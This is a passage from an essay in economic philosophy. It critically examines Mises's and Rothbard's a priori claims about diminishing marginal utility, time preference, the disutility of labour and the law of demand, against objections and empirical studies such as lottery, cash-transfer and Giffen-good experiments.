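An observer also could not catch Crusoe breaking it by watching a single act, because an allotment is a plan for a whole stock and he carries out only one part of it at a time. His act shows which end he ranked highest, but not how he ranked the others. If he builds his boat when he could have fished from the shore or foraged, two versions of the model can both fit everything he does and still differ on which of the other two he would have preferred.

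Mises wrote that the law "is already implied in the category of action". Komendarczyk and colleagues think he was right, because he held that all action is rational and that rational action includes ranking one's ends and giving scarce means to the most urgent of them. On that reading, the action axiom already contains the extra premises.

This reading makes the law follow from the axiom, but it removes the best argument for the axiom. Someone who denies that people act may show, by denying it, that he has a purpose. He doesn't show that he ranks every end within his reach, or that he never washes with water when he ranks drinking it higher. One can get both the certainty and the law only by switching between two meanings of "act", as Macaulay accused James Mill of doing with "self-interest".

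### The thirty-log cabin

The proof also assumed that exactly one bucket serves the lowest-ranked use. This assumption is not among the five premises, and MU0 would allow several buckets to share a use.

Suppose it takes thirty logs to build a cabin. A man with twenty-nine can only burn them, one each evening, but a thirtieth lets him build the cabin. The thirtieth log seems to be worth far more to him than the twenty-ninth was, so marginal utility has risen. Once he has thirty, each log seems to be worth a whole cabin, because he can't build it if he loses any one of them.

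Komendarczyk and colleagues reply that a log is the wrong unit. They follow Rothbard in counting "technological units", the smallest quantities of a good that enter into a person's action. For the cabin, the unit is thirty logs, so one unit again serves one use. Rothbard similarly said that if a man can add or give up horses only in pairs, the law applies to pairs.

This is a fair reply if someone settles the unit beforehand, for instance by reading the plans of the cabin. The law then implies that the man will use a second load of thirty logs for something he wants less than the first cabin, and that might be wrong. Perhaps he really wants an inn, which takes sixty logs, and the first thirty were only enough for a hut. A defender could then say the unit was sixty logs. But if the defender may choose the unit after seeing what the man does, nothing the man does can count against the law.

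Sometimes no single unit fits, because different uses of a good require different amounts of it. Wysocki (2021), in *The problem of indifference and homogeneity in Austrian economics*, gives a case in which a man can throw one egg at an enemy's window, scramble two, or make an omelette with three. He asks how many economic goods three eggs are, and leaves the question open. Suppose the man likes omelettes best and throwing eggs least. With one egg he throws it, with two he scrambles them, and with three he makes an omelette, so each extra egg serves a more urgent want than the last, which contradicts the law. We can avoid the contradiction by counting in threes, but the law then implies nothing about what he would give for a second or third egg.

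The redefinition is best understood as limiting the law to goods of which each use takes one unit. Loaves of bread come close enough to meeting this condition, but the logs for an unfinished cabin do not. We therefore have to look at a good and its uses to find out whether the law applies.

### Nozick and the 72nd pound of butter

In 1977 the philosopher Robert Nozick raised another difficulty about units. The law compares units of the same good, but two pounds of butter seem to be units of the same good only if their owner is indifferent between them. Rothbard had held that indifference has no place in economics, yet his account of the law includes a man who values each pound of butter "perfectly equally with any other pound".

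To have any content, the law needs a test of whether two things are the same good that does not depend on the law itself. Wysocki shows why we cannot do without indifference by defining units of the same good as units that obey the law. The law would then be that if each unit in a collection is worth less than the one before, each unit in it is worth less than the one before.

Block's 1980 answer used the example of a man who has 100 pounds of butter and sells one of them, which happens to be the 72nd. Block held that the pounds were interchangeable until the man decided to sell. From then on, in Block's view, the 99 pounds he kept and the pound he sold were two different goods, and he preferred the butter he kept. Hoppe found this implausible in *A Note on Preference and Indifference in Economic Analysis* (2005), since the butter itself had not changed. Wysocki adds that if the man valued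 all the pounds equally, Block cannot explain why he sold the 72nd, and if he valued that one least, the pounds were never interchangeable.

Hoppe's own answer relies on a point by the philosopher John Searle. Someone who walks to Hyde Park may also be moving towards Patagonia, but he isn't trying to do that. Similarly, the man with the butter chose to give up *a* pound for some money, which shows that he strictly preferred the money to a pound of butter. The pound he gave up was the 72nd, but he did not choose it over the 71st, so he can be indifferent between the pounds. Hoppe applies the same reasoning to a harder case, in which a mother loves her two drowning sons equally and can save only one. If she saves Peter, she shows that she prefers one living son to none, but not that she prefers Peter to Paul.

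Block (2009), in *Rejoinder to Hoppe on Indifference*, asked what "interchangeable" could mean other than "indifferent between". That is a good question for anyone who wants to do without indifference altogether, but Wysocki, who defends Hoppe, accepts the point. He allows indifference into the theory and excludes it only from choice. In *Rejoinder to Block on indifference*, Wysocki has since accused Block of coming dangerously close to behaviourism, which would be an odd position for a follower of Mises.

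Hoppe's answer seems to be the best of these, but it makes whether the butter is one good or two depend on what the seller had in mind, and nobody can see that by watching the sale. Inspecting the goods is not enough either, because to most people a ring from a fiancé and a physically identical ring from a stranger are different goods.

Wysocki borrows a test from the philosopher Derek Parfit, under which we leave out of the description any detail that made no difference to the person's decision. If the man would have sold the 71st pound just as readily, the number was irrelevant. This gives the law the separate test of sameness it needed, and we can often apply it, for example by asking him to swap one pound for another. But it is a test of what he would have done in other circumstances, and Rothbard's demonstrated preference covers only what the man did.

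Komendarczyk and colleagues do not take sides. MU2 requires only that any unit of a good *can* serve the same uses as any other, and they acknowledge that even this requirement assumes a position on what counts as the same good.

### A ranking at one moment

Wysocki restates the law as a comparison between the supply a person has and the supply he might have had, at a single moment and on a single ranking of wants. In his example, a man has three eggs and wants, in order of importance, to throw one at his enemy's window, eat one hard-boiled and eat one soft-boiled. His marginal egg is therefore worth a soft-boiled egg to him. If he had only two eggs and the same ranking, his marginal egg would be worth a hard-boiled one, which he values more.

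The law is therefore not about how much people enjoy things. Crusoe may enjoy a wash far more than a drink and still put drinking first because he needs it. His ranking also doesn't show how much more he values one use than another. The third bucket may be worth nearly as much to him as the second, or hardly anything.

The law also does not determine what people will do later. Someone trying olives for the first time may dislike the first, quite like the second and badly want a third. Her case does not contradict the law, because her ranking changed while she was eating, and the formal system by design has no axiom connecting a person's rankings at different times. For the same reason, nobody could have used the law to predict that she would stop after one.

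Finally, every ranking in the system belongs to one person, and nothing in it compares one person's wants with another's. People often use diminishing marginal utility to argue for taxing the rich to help the poor, on the ground that £100 matters less to a rich man than to a poor one. That claim is very plausible, but deriving it requires a premise that puts both men's wants on one scale. Without that premise, the law could establish at most that an extra £100 matters less to the rich man than it would if he had less money.

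## Sooner over later, and leisure over labour

Crusoe's ranking of uses for his water holds at one moment, so it leaves open whether he would rather have a drink now or this evening. Mises thought the answer also follows from the concept of action. His law of time preference is that everyone prefers a satisfaction sooner to the same satisfaction later, other things being equal. He also thought people prefer leisure to work, other things being equal, and called this the disutility of labour. He held that we know the claim about time a priori but the claim about labour only from experience. Since both are claims about what everyone prefers, it is not obvious why only one needs evidence.

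### The jar of jam

Mises argued for time preference from the fact that people consume things at all. Suppose a woman has a jar of jam that will keep for ever. His argument is roughly this:

1. If she opens the jar today, when she could have kept it, she prefers jam today to jam later.
2. If she did not prefer jam sooner, she would leave the jar until tomorrow.
3. Tomorrow she would face the same choice and make it in the same way, so she would never eat the jam.
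4. People do eat, so they prefer satisfactions sooner.

Nozick (1977) made three objections in *On Austrian methodology*, where he also raised the problem about butter. Mises Wire's *Nozick on Time Preference* quotes the objections and tries to answer them.

One possibility is that the woman doesn't care when she eats the jam, and opens it today because she has no reason to wait. Mises Wire replies that, for Mises, a choice always shows a preference, never indifference. But if Hoppe was right that the man with the butter chose to sell a pound of it, not a particular pound, the woman may likewise have chosen to have some jam without choosing today over tomorrow.

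Mises had a separate argument against indifference to time. In the chapter that Econlib's *Time* reprints, he wrote that someone who acts "cannot be neutral with regard to the lapse of time", because acting involves distinguishing the time before the act from the time after it. Even if that is right, it doesn't rule out a woman who would rather have her jam later, since she isn't neutral either.

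Nozick also pointed out that people sometimes act now because they will not get another chance. Mises Wire answers that Mises was discussing goods that keep. This is fair, but it limits the argument to such goods, whereas Mises concluded that no action of any kind is thinkable without time preference.

Nozick's remaining objection is the most damaging. At most, eating the jam shows that the woman preferred jam sooner when she ate it. She may have had no such preference the day before. Suppose that eating the jam is worth 10 to her whenever she does it, and that looking forward to it adds 2 a day for three days, after which waiting becomes a nuisance and lowers the value by 1 a day. On Monday, she values jam that day at 10, jam on Thursday at 16 and jam on Friday at 15. So she waits until Thursday, and then eats it. She preferred later to sooner for three days, yet she still ate the jam. Step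 3 fails because it assumes that her attitude to waiting never changes, which is the kind of constancy that Rothbard refused to assume. It also assumes that she will always have another day. Even though the jam keeps for ever, a woman who always wanted to put it off would still eat it on what she knew to be her last day.

Mises Wire replies that, for Austrians, people have no preferences when they are not acting, so we can say nothing about a woman's preferences in the days before she ate her jam. But Mises counted deliberate idleness as action. If she left the jar on the shelf on purpose, she was acting, and by the principle of demonstrated preference she showed that she preferred to eat the jam later.

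Mises accepted that someone who puts off consuming a thing prefers the satisfaction it will give later to the one it could give now. He thought this consistent with his law of time preference because the later satisfaction may be greater. But the same explanation is available for eating now, since someone may eat today because she is hungrier than she expects to be tomorrow. Mises took eating now as evidence of time preference and waiting as evidence of a greater satisfaction later, but nothing in the acts themselves justifies treating them differently.

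Mises's argument about money has the same weakness. A man who spends $100 today, when he could have had $104 in a year, values the $100 today more. If he invests it instead, Mises said, this shows only that he values $104 in a year more than $100 now. So nothing the man does with his money can count against the law.

### Ice in winter

The standard counterexample is that in January most people would rather have a block of ice next July than one today. Mises answered that these are different commodities, because winter ice becomes summer ice only if someone stores it by a special process. Mises Daily's *Study Guide to Human Action, Chapter XVIII* calls this answer curious because it relies on the technology of storage, whereas other defenders of the law appeal to the consumer's experience. The answer also does not cover a case where a merchant offers a householder delivery either today or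 in July. She does not have to store anything, and she will still choose July.

In a passage that Wysocki quotes, Rothbard answered that the law compares satisfactions, not physical objects. Ice in summer gives a different and greater satisfaction than ice in winter, so the two are different goods and the law does not apply. Mises Daily applies the same idea to bananas. Someone who has just eaten three would rather have a fourth tomorrow, but a banana on a full stomach does not give the same satisfaction. It adds that the phrase "other things being equal" is then redundant, because if other things were not equal, the satisfaction would not be the same.

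Wysocki calls Rothbard's answer circular. If preferring something later shows that it is a different good, then nobody can prefer the same good later, and the law rules out no behaviour. As with the pounds of butter, the law needs an independent test of whether two goods are the same.

One possible test is to imagine both things arriving at the same time. If the householder would not then care which of the two blocks she received, they are the same good to her. This test gives the law some content but also makes it false, since she prefers the July delivery.

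A defender could try to rule out the ice example with a stricter test that counts two satisfactions as the same only if everything about them except the date is the same, including the weather, the person's appetite and what else she has eaten. But this test would also rule out Mises's evidence from the jam, because jam today and jam tomorrow would almost never be the same satisfaction. A woman who eats her jam today would therefore not have shown that she prefers the *same* satisfaction sooner.

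Misers were a harder case for Mises. He said that a miser who spends a little on food prefers some satisfaction sooner rather than later. He called misers who starve themselves cases of "a pathological withering away of vital energy", much as he had called people unable to act "practically not human". Mises Daily comments that this description does not explain how a starving miser satisfies the law of time preference.

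### Nozick's evolutionary alternative

Nozick accepted that people usually want things sooner. In passages that Mises Wire's *Nozick Once Again* quotes, he pointed out that a reward affects an animal's behaviour less the longer the animal must wait for it, and he assumed that animals do not calculate. He reasoned that an animal that puts off a meal may lose it or die first, so if a tendency to favour early rewards arose by chance and parents passed it on, animals with that tendency would leave more offspring. People have probably inherited it too. He thought economists should accept time preference as a fact about human biology, just as Mises accepted the disutility of labour as an empirical fact.

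Mises came close to this view in a footnote, calling time preference "an inherent feature of the behavior of all living things". He cannot have deduced this from the concept of action, because he thought most living things do not act.

Nozick's explanation raised a puzzle that he called double discounting. Suppose evolution has made a woman value a reward a year away 10% less, as a rough allowance for the chance that she will never receive it. If she then calculates a 10% chance of not receiving it and reduces its value again, she counts the same risk twice and values the reward at 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of an immediate one.

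Mises Wire objects that the evolutionary story is speculative and that nobody has shown the inherited rate to be the best. It adds that even if the rate were best for leaving offspring, people may have other aims. These are reasonable objections to the puzzle, but they don't help Mises. Anyone can accept that people usually prefer things sooner without accepting any particular explanation, and observation is the obvious way to find out how common that preference is.

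### Kisses, shocks and restaurants

In 1987 the economist George Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay now to get or avoid various things, either immediately or after delays of up to ten years. The longer they had to wait for a gain of four dollars, the less they offered. But they offered the most for a kiss from a film star of their choice when it was three days away. They would also pay more to avoid an electric shock in a year's time than to avoid one straight away. Loewenstein argued that this was because people savour good things in advance and dread bad ones.

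The students only imagined the kisses and the shocks, but in 2006 the neuroscientist Gregory Berns and his colleagues gave real shocks to the feet of 32 volunteers and let them choose between shocks of different strengths and delays. Nine disliked waiting so much that they would take a stronger shock soon rather than a weaker one later. A defender of Mises might say, naturally enough, that they wanted relief sooner. But if they had put the shock off, he could have said that they wanted to be comfortable for longer now.

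A defender of the law will find the kiss harder to redescribe. He can say that a kiss in three days comes with three days of pleasant anticipation, so it is more satisfying than a kiss now. This is probably true, and it is Loewenstein's explanation. But we then cannot predict from the law alone when the students would want the kiss, because that depends on how much they enjoy looking forward to things.

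People also like to save the best for last. In 1993 Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about two free dinners, one at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek one. Most preferred the French dinner, and 80% of these would rather have it in one month than in two. But when they were to have both dinners, a month apart, 57% put the Greek one first.

Loewenstein and Prelec also asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to plan two weekends away, one with an irritating aunt and one with former colleagues they liked. When the trips were on consecutive weekends, 90% put the aunt first. When one trip was this weekend and the other was half a year away, only 52% did. Apparently people want things to improve when they think of events as a series, but are less patient when the better event is months away.

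More recent work suggests that savouring and impatience often occur together. In 2020 David Hardisty and Elke Weber reported that waiting for something good is both pleasant and frustrating, while waiting for something bad is mostly unpleasant. They used this to explain why people are keener to have good things now than to put bad things off.

In *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, Callender (2022) writes that studies suggest people "often" want pleasures sooner and pains later.

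### Usually, for money

Much of the evidence for time preference comes from choices about money. In the largest international study, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries in 2022. Each person chose between a sum now and a larger sum in a year, with amounts in local currency and based on typical local incomes. In the United States the first choice was between $500 now and $550 in a year. Those who took the $500 were then offered $600 in a year and, if they still refused, $750. Those who chose to wait for $550 were asked whether they would also wait for $510 or $505.

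Ruggeri and colleagues found that people in all kinds of countries valued later money less, and were inconsistent about it in similar ways. For example, many were more patient about large sums than small ones. Poorer and richer people showed much the same inconsistencies, but people in countries with more inequality and worse financial conditions tended to favour money now.

This is good evidence that people around the world commonly prefer earlier money. It is not evidence that everyone prefers earlier *satisfactions*, because people need not spend money when they receive it. Someone who takes $500 now may expect prices to rise, doubt that the researchers will pay, or owe rent on Friday. Someone who waits for $505 may still want her holiday this summer and can pay for it from savings. Even a very impatient person who could borrow at 5% would do well to choose the $550, because she could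 borrow $500 today and repay $525.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using experiences or effort instead of money. In 2015 Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had about a hundred students divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. When the earlier date arrived and the students chose again, they gave themselves about 9% less work for that day than they had planned. They showed much less bias towards the present in choices about money. In 2021 Taisuke Imai and colleagues pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles and also found a modest average bias towards the present, which was stronger for effort than for money.

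None of this isolates a preference for the sooner date as such. In *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, Rizzo and Whitman respond to the suggestion that people should not discount the future at all once everything else that matters has been taken into account. They doubt that anyone could separate out everything else, because people who have to wait know that they may die first, that their tastes may change and that they may become less able to enjoy things. If that is right, nobody can check the strict version of Mises's law, which says that a preference for sooner always remains when all such differences are gone. The experiments provide good support for a different and useful claim, that most people want most good things sooner, particularly money. There are exceptions, such as when people choose to take a holiday later.

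### What experience teaches about work

Mises claimed less about labour. He wrote that the disutility of labour is "not of a categorial and aprioristic character", and that we can think without contradiction of a world in which work causes no uneasiness. People in that world would work until they were exhausted, and would rest only in order to work again. He included the disutility of labour in his theory because work does cause uneasiness in the real world. Rothbard later similarly listed the value of leisure among his empirical postulates.

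Mises changed his view of what the disutility of labour means. According to *The Development and Application of the Disutility of Labor in Marginalist Theory* (Yen, Turnipseed and Borodkin, 2026), he treated disutility as unpleasantness in his earlier book *Socialism*. A graph in the book shows work starting out disagreeable, becoming enjoyable once the worker has got going, and becoming disagreeable again as he tires. In *Human Action*, disutility is mainly the leisure a worker gives up. Mises wrote that experience does not teach us this directly. We see people turn down money they could earn by working longer, and infer that they value leisure.

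Rothbard had a reason to prefer the later version. Graf's *The labor, leisure, and happiness game* reproduces a letter in which Rothbard rejected the idea that people could be happy only at rest, and said that they are happiest when "engaged in productive activity". Someone who loves her job still gives up free time to do it.

### Can the value of leisure be deduced?

Fegley and Israel, in *The Disutility of Labor*, argue that Mises conceded too much. They agree that we can imagine work without pain, but not work without a cost. Their argument is roughly as follows:

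1. Labour is the use of one's body as a means, and people work in order to consume.
2. Consuming also takes time and the use of one's body.
3. Someone who is using her body as a means is not using it to enjoy what she has earned, so she has to stop working in order to consume.
4. Leisure is therefore something that every consumer needs, and its value follows from the concept of action.

They add that a person who never stopped working would not really be labouring, because her activity would have become an end in itself. They see no need for a special premise to explain why people stop working before they are exhausted. As people earn more, the next hour's pay satisfies less urgent wants, and eventually an hour of free time is worth more to them than the pay.

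In *The Disutility of Labor*, Salerno replies that they have changed the definition of leisure. It starts as the absence of labour and becomes the use of one's body for consumption, which gives it value by definition. He describes several worlds in which people act but do not value leisure. In one, everyone works until their capacity for work runs out, and the forced rest that follows leaves plenty of time for all the consuming they want, so nobody gives up any enjoyment by working. In another, people can work at full effort and enjoy everything they consume at the same time. In a third, each person controls two bodies, one for working and one for consuming.

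These worlds are strange but seem coherent, and one coherent world is enough to show that the value of leisure does not follow from the fact that people act. Salerno also points out that Austrian economists have proved theorems, such as that saving raises real wages, on the assumption that the amount of labour is fixed whatever the wage. If that assumption contradicted the concept of action, it should have led to contradictions further on.

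Fegley and Israel are right about something more limited. In our world, to use Nozick's example (quoted in Mises Wire's *Robert Nozick on Austrian Economics*), it is hard to listen to a string quartet while operating a steam drill, so people who want to do both must stop drilling at some point. Nozick also thought that economists could do without the disutility of labour, but he derived the value of leisure from facts about which activities people can combine, and did not claim that these facts were a priori. Mises Wire correctly replies that they do not exclude a man who always prefers more work to the quartet. Such a man has to choose between the two, but he may still choose work.

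Yen and colleagues think both sides are mistaken, because people choose between particular acts, not between labour and leisure in general. An employee who finishes a project may be giving up the chance to answer her emails, which is also work. This is a good point about what she gives up in a particular hour, but it doesn't establish whether she will go home at six. That depends on whether she ranks free time high enough.

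### The axiom LB1

Like Mises, Komendarczyk and colleagues treat the burden of labour as contingent, and they add an axiom for it, LB1, to their system. LB1 states that an act of labour and an act that is not labour never have the same end. In other words, people work only for what their work produces.

From this they derive what they call the disutility of labour. If a man works when he could have done something that isn't labour, he ranks the end of his work above the end he gave up. This follows because LB1 implies that the two ends are different, and an earlier axiom implies that a person ranks the end he chooses above any other he could have pursued.

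This proposition is weaker than its name suggests, because it would be equally true of a man who hated free time and worked every hour he could. The proof that each further hour of labour requires a greater sacrifice treats free hours as units of a good and applies the law of diminishing marginal utility, with all its premises. If Crusoe can pick 20 berries an hour, he gives up his least valued use of free time for the first hour of picking, perhaps exploring the island, and then gives up swimming and rest for later hours. Each further 20 berries also serve a less urgent want. He stops when the next free hour is worth more to him than the next 20 berries. Whether he stops after two hours or fourteen depends on how he ranks berries and free time, which the axioms do not specify.

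LB1 itself has exceptions. A violinist may accept a fee to play a piece she would happily have played at home, so her work and her leisure seem to have the same end. Komendarczyk and colleagues say that an activity could be both productive and its own reward in a world unlike the one Mises described, but many activities in our world are both. They could answer that her end at the concert is music and a fee, while her end at home is music alone. But if we may always divide ends this finely, LB1 is compatible with any amount of enjoyment at work.

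### What people do with money they did not earn

Mises's own inference suggests that a better way to find out how much people value leisure is to see whether they work less when they can afford to. Comparing the working hours of rich and poor people proves little, because they differ in many other ways. Lotteries avoid much of this problem, because chance determines which players win.

In 2001 Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote published a study of people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s, many of whom had won prizes paid in yearly instalments. Winners earned about 11 cents less for every extra dollar they received each year. In 2017 David Cesarini and colleagues found a similarly modest effect in Swedish records, where winners' annual earnings fell by about 1% of the prize and stayed lower for years. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found a larger effect in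 American tax records in 2024, with each extra dollar of unearned income reducing earnings by about 50 cents.

Of 117 American lottery winners who answered a 2004 survey by Richard Arvey and colleagues, about 85% had kept working. This doesn't show that most people would work if they didn't need the money, because many of the prizes were too small to live on and people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't.

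Eva Vivalt and colleagues ran a randomised trial of cash payments in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. In the first results, published in 2024, the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. A later revision put these reductions at 3.9 percentage points and one to two hours a week. Recipients' own yearly income, excluding the payments, was roughly $2,000 lower. Their partners also worked somewhat less. Recipients spent the largest share of their freed time on leisure.

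A smaller German trial paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years. According to results published in 2025, they worked about as many hours as the comparison group, but with so few recipients, the trial could easily have missed a reduction of an hour or two.

Together, these studies support Mises's claim as a claim about people on average. When people have more money, they usually buy some free time with it, though often not very much. The size of the effect differs several-fold between studies and cannot be deduced from the concept of action. Even its direction cannot be deduced without a further premise about what people want, because if money made them want expensive new hobbies more than it made them want time off, they might work longer hours.

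### People who would rather be busy

Some experiments suggest that doing nothing is not attractive in itself. In 2010 the psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues had 98 students fill in a questionnaire, then choose how to spend the next quarter of an hour. They could hand the questionnaire in nearby and wait, or walk to a place several minutes away and back. Either way they would receive a sweet. When both places offered the same sweets, 32% of students took the walk. When the places offered different sweets, which the students liked about equally, 59% did. Those who walked also felt better afterwards than those who waited.

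Hsee and colleagues concluded that people dislike being idle but want a reason to be busy, and that even a poor reason is enough. Without a reason, two-thirds of the students stayed where they were.

Mises could have said that the walkers were not labouring, because they were walking for its own sake. He treated mountaineering this way, as effort that a person enjoys. This protects his claim, but only by not counting enjoyable effort as ordinary labour. The experiment does count against the belief that people always prefer inactivity to effort when the reward is the same. Mises came close to stating this belief in *Human Action*, where he wrote that people consider not working "a state of affairs more satisfactory than working".

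### Why the two claims have different standing

Mises denied that the disutility of labour is a priori because we can think of a world without it. Salerno used the same test against Fegley and Israel, and time preference seems to fail it too. According to Salerno, Mises wrote in an earlier book, *Epistemological Problems of Economics*, that praxeology could deal with imaginary beings who never aged or died and so did not care how much time passed. If such beings could act, action does not require time preference. Mises may have changed his mind before he wrote *Human Action*, but we can also easily imagine a mortal who prefers to wait, such as the woman who saves her jam until Thursday.

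The best case for treating the claims differently is that every action takes time, whereas work is a burden only to creatures with bodies and minds like ours. In a passage that Wysocki quotes, Rothbard argued that because time is always scarce, people want to achieve any given end as quickly as possible. This is a good reason to want a *task* to take less time, because finishing it early leaves time for other things. If a woman can bake an equally good loaf in one hour or two, she will usually choose the quicker way. But having a kiss on Monday rather than Thursday doesn't save any time, because the kiss takes just as long on either day.

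Both claims can be made certain by definition. If two satisfactions count as the same only when nobody would rather wait for the later one, time preference is certain. If leisure means using one's body to enjoy things, and enjoying things is the purpose of work, the value of leisure is certain too. Without such definitions, both claims are contingent, and the evidence indicates that both are usually true. Fegley and Israel wanted to treat both as a priori, while Nozick wanted to treat both as empirical. Either approach would be more consistent than Mises's.

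Mises had a practical reason to treat time preference and the disutility of labour differently. He explained interest by time preference, so if time preference could be absent, interest as he explained it could be too. Even so, deducing a positive rate of interest takes more than the law of time preference. *Praxeological Time Preference and Interest* distinguishes time preference in Mises's sense from valuing $100 today above $100 in a year, and sets out the further assumptions needed. The disutility of labour mattered less to his system because, as Salerno showed, the theorem about saving and wages holds even if everyone works a fixed number of hours.

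## Demand curves: what budgets settle and what tastes settle

The claim that people buy less of a good when its price rises seems much safer than Mises's claims about time and leisure. Economists call it the law of demand. If it holds, a demand curve, which shows how much people would buy at each price, slopes down. Caplan points out that Rothbard considered the law a theorem without exceptions, and quotes him as saying that "demand must either increase or remain the same as the price decreases".

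A price rise might reduce purchases because of what people want or because of what they can afford. Rothbard argued from what people want.

### Rothbard's derivation

For a man buying butter, Rothbard's argument is roughly this:

1. The man ranks pounds of butter and sums of money on a single scale.
2. By the law of diminishing marginal utility, a second pound of butter is worth less to him than the first, and a third is worth less again. Each purchase also leaves him with less money, so he is more reluctant to part with the rest.
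3. The most he would pay therefore falls with each pound, say from £6 to £4 to £3.
4. He buys another pound whenever it costs less than the most he would pay for it. So he buys one pound at £5, two at £3.50 and three at £2.
5. A lower price therefore never leads him to buy less.

This argument requires the premises behind diminishing marginal utility and also the premise that the most he would pay for each pound does not depend on the price of butter. That is nearly true if he spends little on butter. It is much less plausible for a good that takes up most of a household's budget, because a rise in its price makes the household poorer, and poorer people may want different things.

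### One price, two effects

When the price of bread rises, bread costs more compared with other goods, which gives people a reason to switch to those goods. Economists call this the substitution effect. People's money also buys less, and the change in their purchases that results from being poorer is the income effect. The Russian economist Eugen Slutsky separated the two effects in 1915, and John Hicks and Roy Allen developed the analysis in 1934, according to the short history in *Indifference in economics* (Giza, 2024).

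To isolate the substitution effect, economists imagine giving a shopper just enough extra money to afford her old basket at the new prices. She bought basket *x* at the old prices *p*, and with the extra money she buys basket *x′* at the new prices *p′*.

- She spends all her money, so *p′*·*x′* = *p′*·*x*.
- She could have bought *x* again and chose *x′*. If her choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference, *x′* was not cheaper than *x* at the old prices, so *p*·*x′* ≥ *p*·*x*.
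- Subtracting gives (*p′* − *p*)·(*x′* − *x*) ≤ 0.

If only the price of bread has risen, this means she does not buy more bread. So consistent preferences determine the direction of the substitution effect. The proof doesn't use indifference, which Giza identifies as the main source of the dispute between Austrian and mainstream economists about consumers, but it assumes that her tastes are the same in both situations.

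Nothing similar holds for the income effect. People buy more of some goods when they become richer, and economists call these normal goods. They buy less of others, such as the cheapest food, which economists call inferior goods. In percentages, the whole effect of a price rise is

ε = εʰ − *b* × ε*ʷ*.

Here ε is the percentage change in a shopper's purchases of a good when its price rises by 1%, and εʰ, the substitution effect, is the change if she is compensated for the price rise. εʰ is never positive. *b* is the share of her budget she spends on the good, and εʷ is the percentage change in her purchases when she becomes 1% richer. If rice takes half her budget and she buys 0.8% less of it when she is 1% richer, the income effect of a 1% price rise is −0.5 × −0.8 = +0.4%. She will buy *more* rice when its price rises unless the substitution effect cuts her purchases by at least 0.4%. For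 salt, *b* is so small that the income effect hardly matters.

### A household with £22

Suppose a household needs ten units of food and has £22 to spend. It prefers meat, which costs £4 a unit, so it buys as much meat as it can while still getting ten units altogether.

| Price of bread | Bread | Meat | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 6 | 4 | £6 + £16 = £22 |
| £2 | 9 | 1 | £18 + £4 = £22 |

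When the price of bread doubles, the household buys nine units instead of six, although its tastes have not changed. Its old basket now costs £28, which is £6 more than it can spend, and bread is still the cheapest way to make up ten units. If someone gave it the missing £6, it would go back to six units of bread and four of meat. The substitution effect is therefore zero here, and the income effect accounts for all three extra units of bread.

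This behaviour has limits. With £40 the household would eat only meat. If bread cost more than £2.20, the household could not afford ten units even if it bought only bread, so it would spend everything on bread and buy less as the price rose.

The household acts, has consistent preferences and uses its money sensibly, yet it breaks the law of demand. This one case shows that the law does not follow from those premises. Rothbard's derivation fails because the value of a seventh unit of bread depends on the price. When bread costs £1, the household has enough food with six units and doesn't need a seventh. When bread costs £2, buying six units leaves £10, which buys only two and a half units of meat, so the household would go hungry without more bread.

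A defender of Rothbard could answer that other things are not equal if the price rise makes the household poorer. The law would then cover only price changes for which the household is compensated, and it would be true for people with consistent preferences. But a baker who raises his prices does not compensate his customers, so he needs a further premise about the income effect to predict what they will do. A defender could also say that bread eaten with hardly any meat is a different good, as Rothbard said of ice in winter and ice in summer, but that would not help the baker decide how many loaves to bake.

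Rothbard accepted income effects elsewhere. Caplan reports that Rothbard thought higher wages might lead people to work less and higher taxes on earnings might lead them to work more, and that he explained the tax case with income and substitution effects. Caplan objects that Rothbard could not derive these effects from his rankings, and that his original account of demand and supply rules them out.

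### Rice in Hunan

Economists call a good a Giffen good if people buy more of it because its price has risen. Alfred Marshall made the idea famous in 1895, crediting Robert Giffen with the observation that poor families bought more bread when it became more expensive, because they could no longer afford meat. For more than a century nobody found a convincing real case. Later studies found that British demand for bread and wheat had sloped down in Marshall's time. The textbook example, potatoes in the Irish famine, is not convincing either. Potatoes were expensive because blight had destroyed much of the crop, so the Irish as a whole could hardly have eaten more of them. Economists had looked for a real case, since, as George Stigler remarked in 1966, an economist who found an exception to the law of demand would be sure of professional immortality.

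Jensen and Miller (2008), in *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, looked for Giffen behaviour where theory predicts it, among people who are poor but not so poor that they eat only the staple. They recruited 1,300 poor urban households in two Chinese provinces, half in Hunan, where the staple is rice, and half in Gansu, where it is wheat. For five months in 2006, randomly chosen households received vouchers that took 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 yuan off each 500 grams of the staple, which normally cost a little over one yuan. The rest received nothing. Before, during and after the voucher period, everyone reported what they had eaten the previous day.

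In Hunan, the vouchers made rice cheaper, and many households ate less of it. When the vouchers ended, those households ate more rice again. The table gives the results as the effect of a 1% price *rise*.

| Households | Change in amount of staple eaten | Evidence that it differs from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hunan, all | +0.24% | Weak |
| Hunan, up to 80% of calories from rice | +0.47% | Strong |
| Hunan, 60–80% of calories from rice | +0.64% | Strong |
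| Hunan, over 80% of calories from rice | −0.59% | Fairly strong |
| Gansu, all | −0.35% | None |
| Gansu, 40–60% of calories from wheat | +1.07% | Weak |

Households that lived almost entirely on rice had little other food to cut back on, so they ate less rice when its price rose. Among Hunan households that ate a reasonable amount of meat, a 1% rise in the price of rice reduced meat consumption by about 1.1%, as we would expect from the example of the £22 household.

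In Hunan, there is little reason to worry that Jensen and Miller searched for groups that gave the answer they wanted. They based the 80% limit on the cost of a minimal diet, and the result held for any limit from 70% to 90%. The danger is greater in Gansu, and they acknowledge it. Most households there ate almost no meat, and the vouchers did not cover ready-made noodles, so people could switch between forms of wheat.

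Buyers had to sign each voucher, and audits found no sign of resale. Resale would have been another possible explanation, because families who sold their vouchers would have been richer and might have eaten less rice for that reason alone. The result also depends on how families manage money. If they could have spread the savings from the vouchers over many years, five months of cheaper rice would hardly have made them richer.

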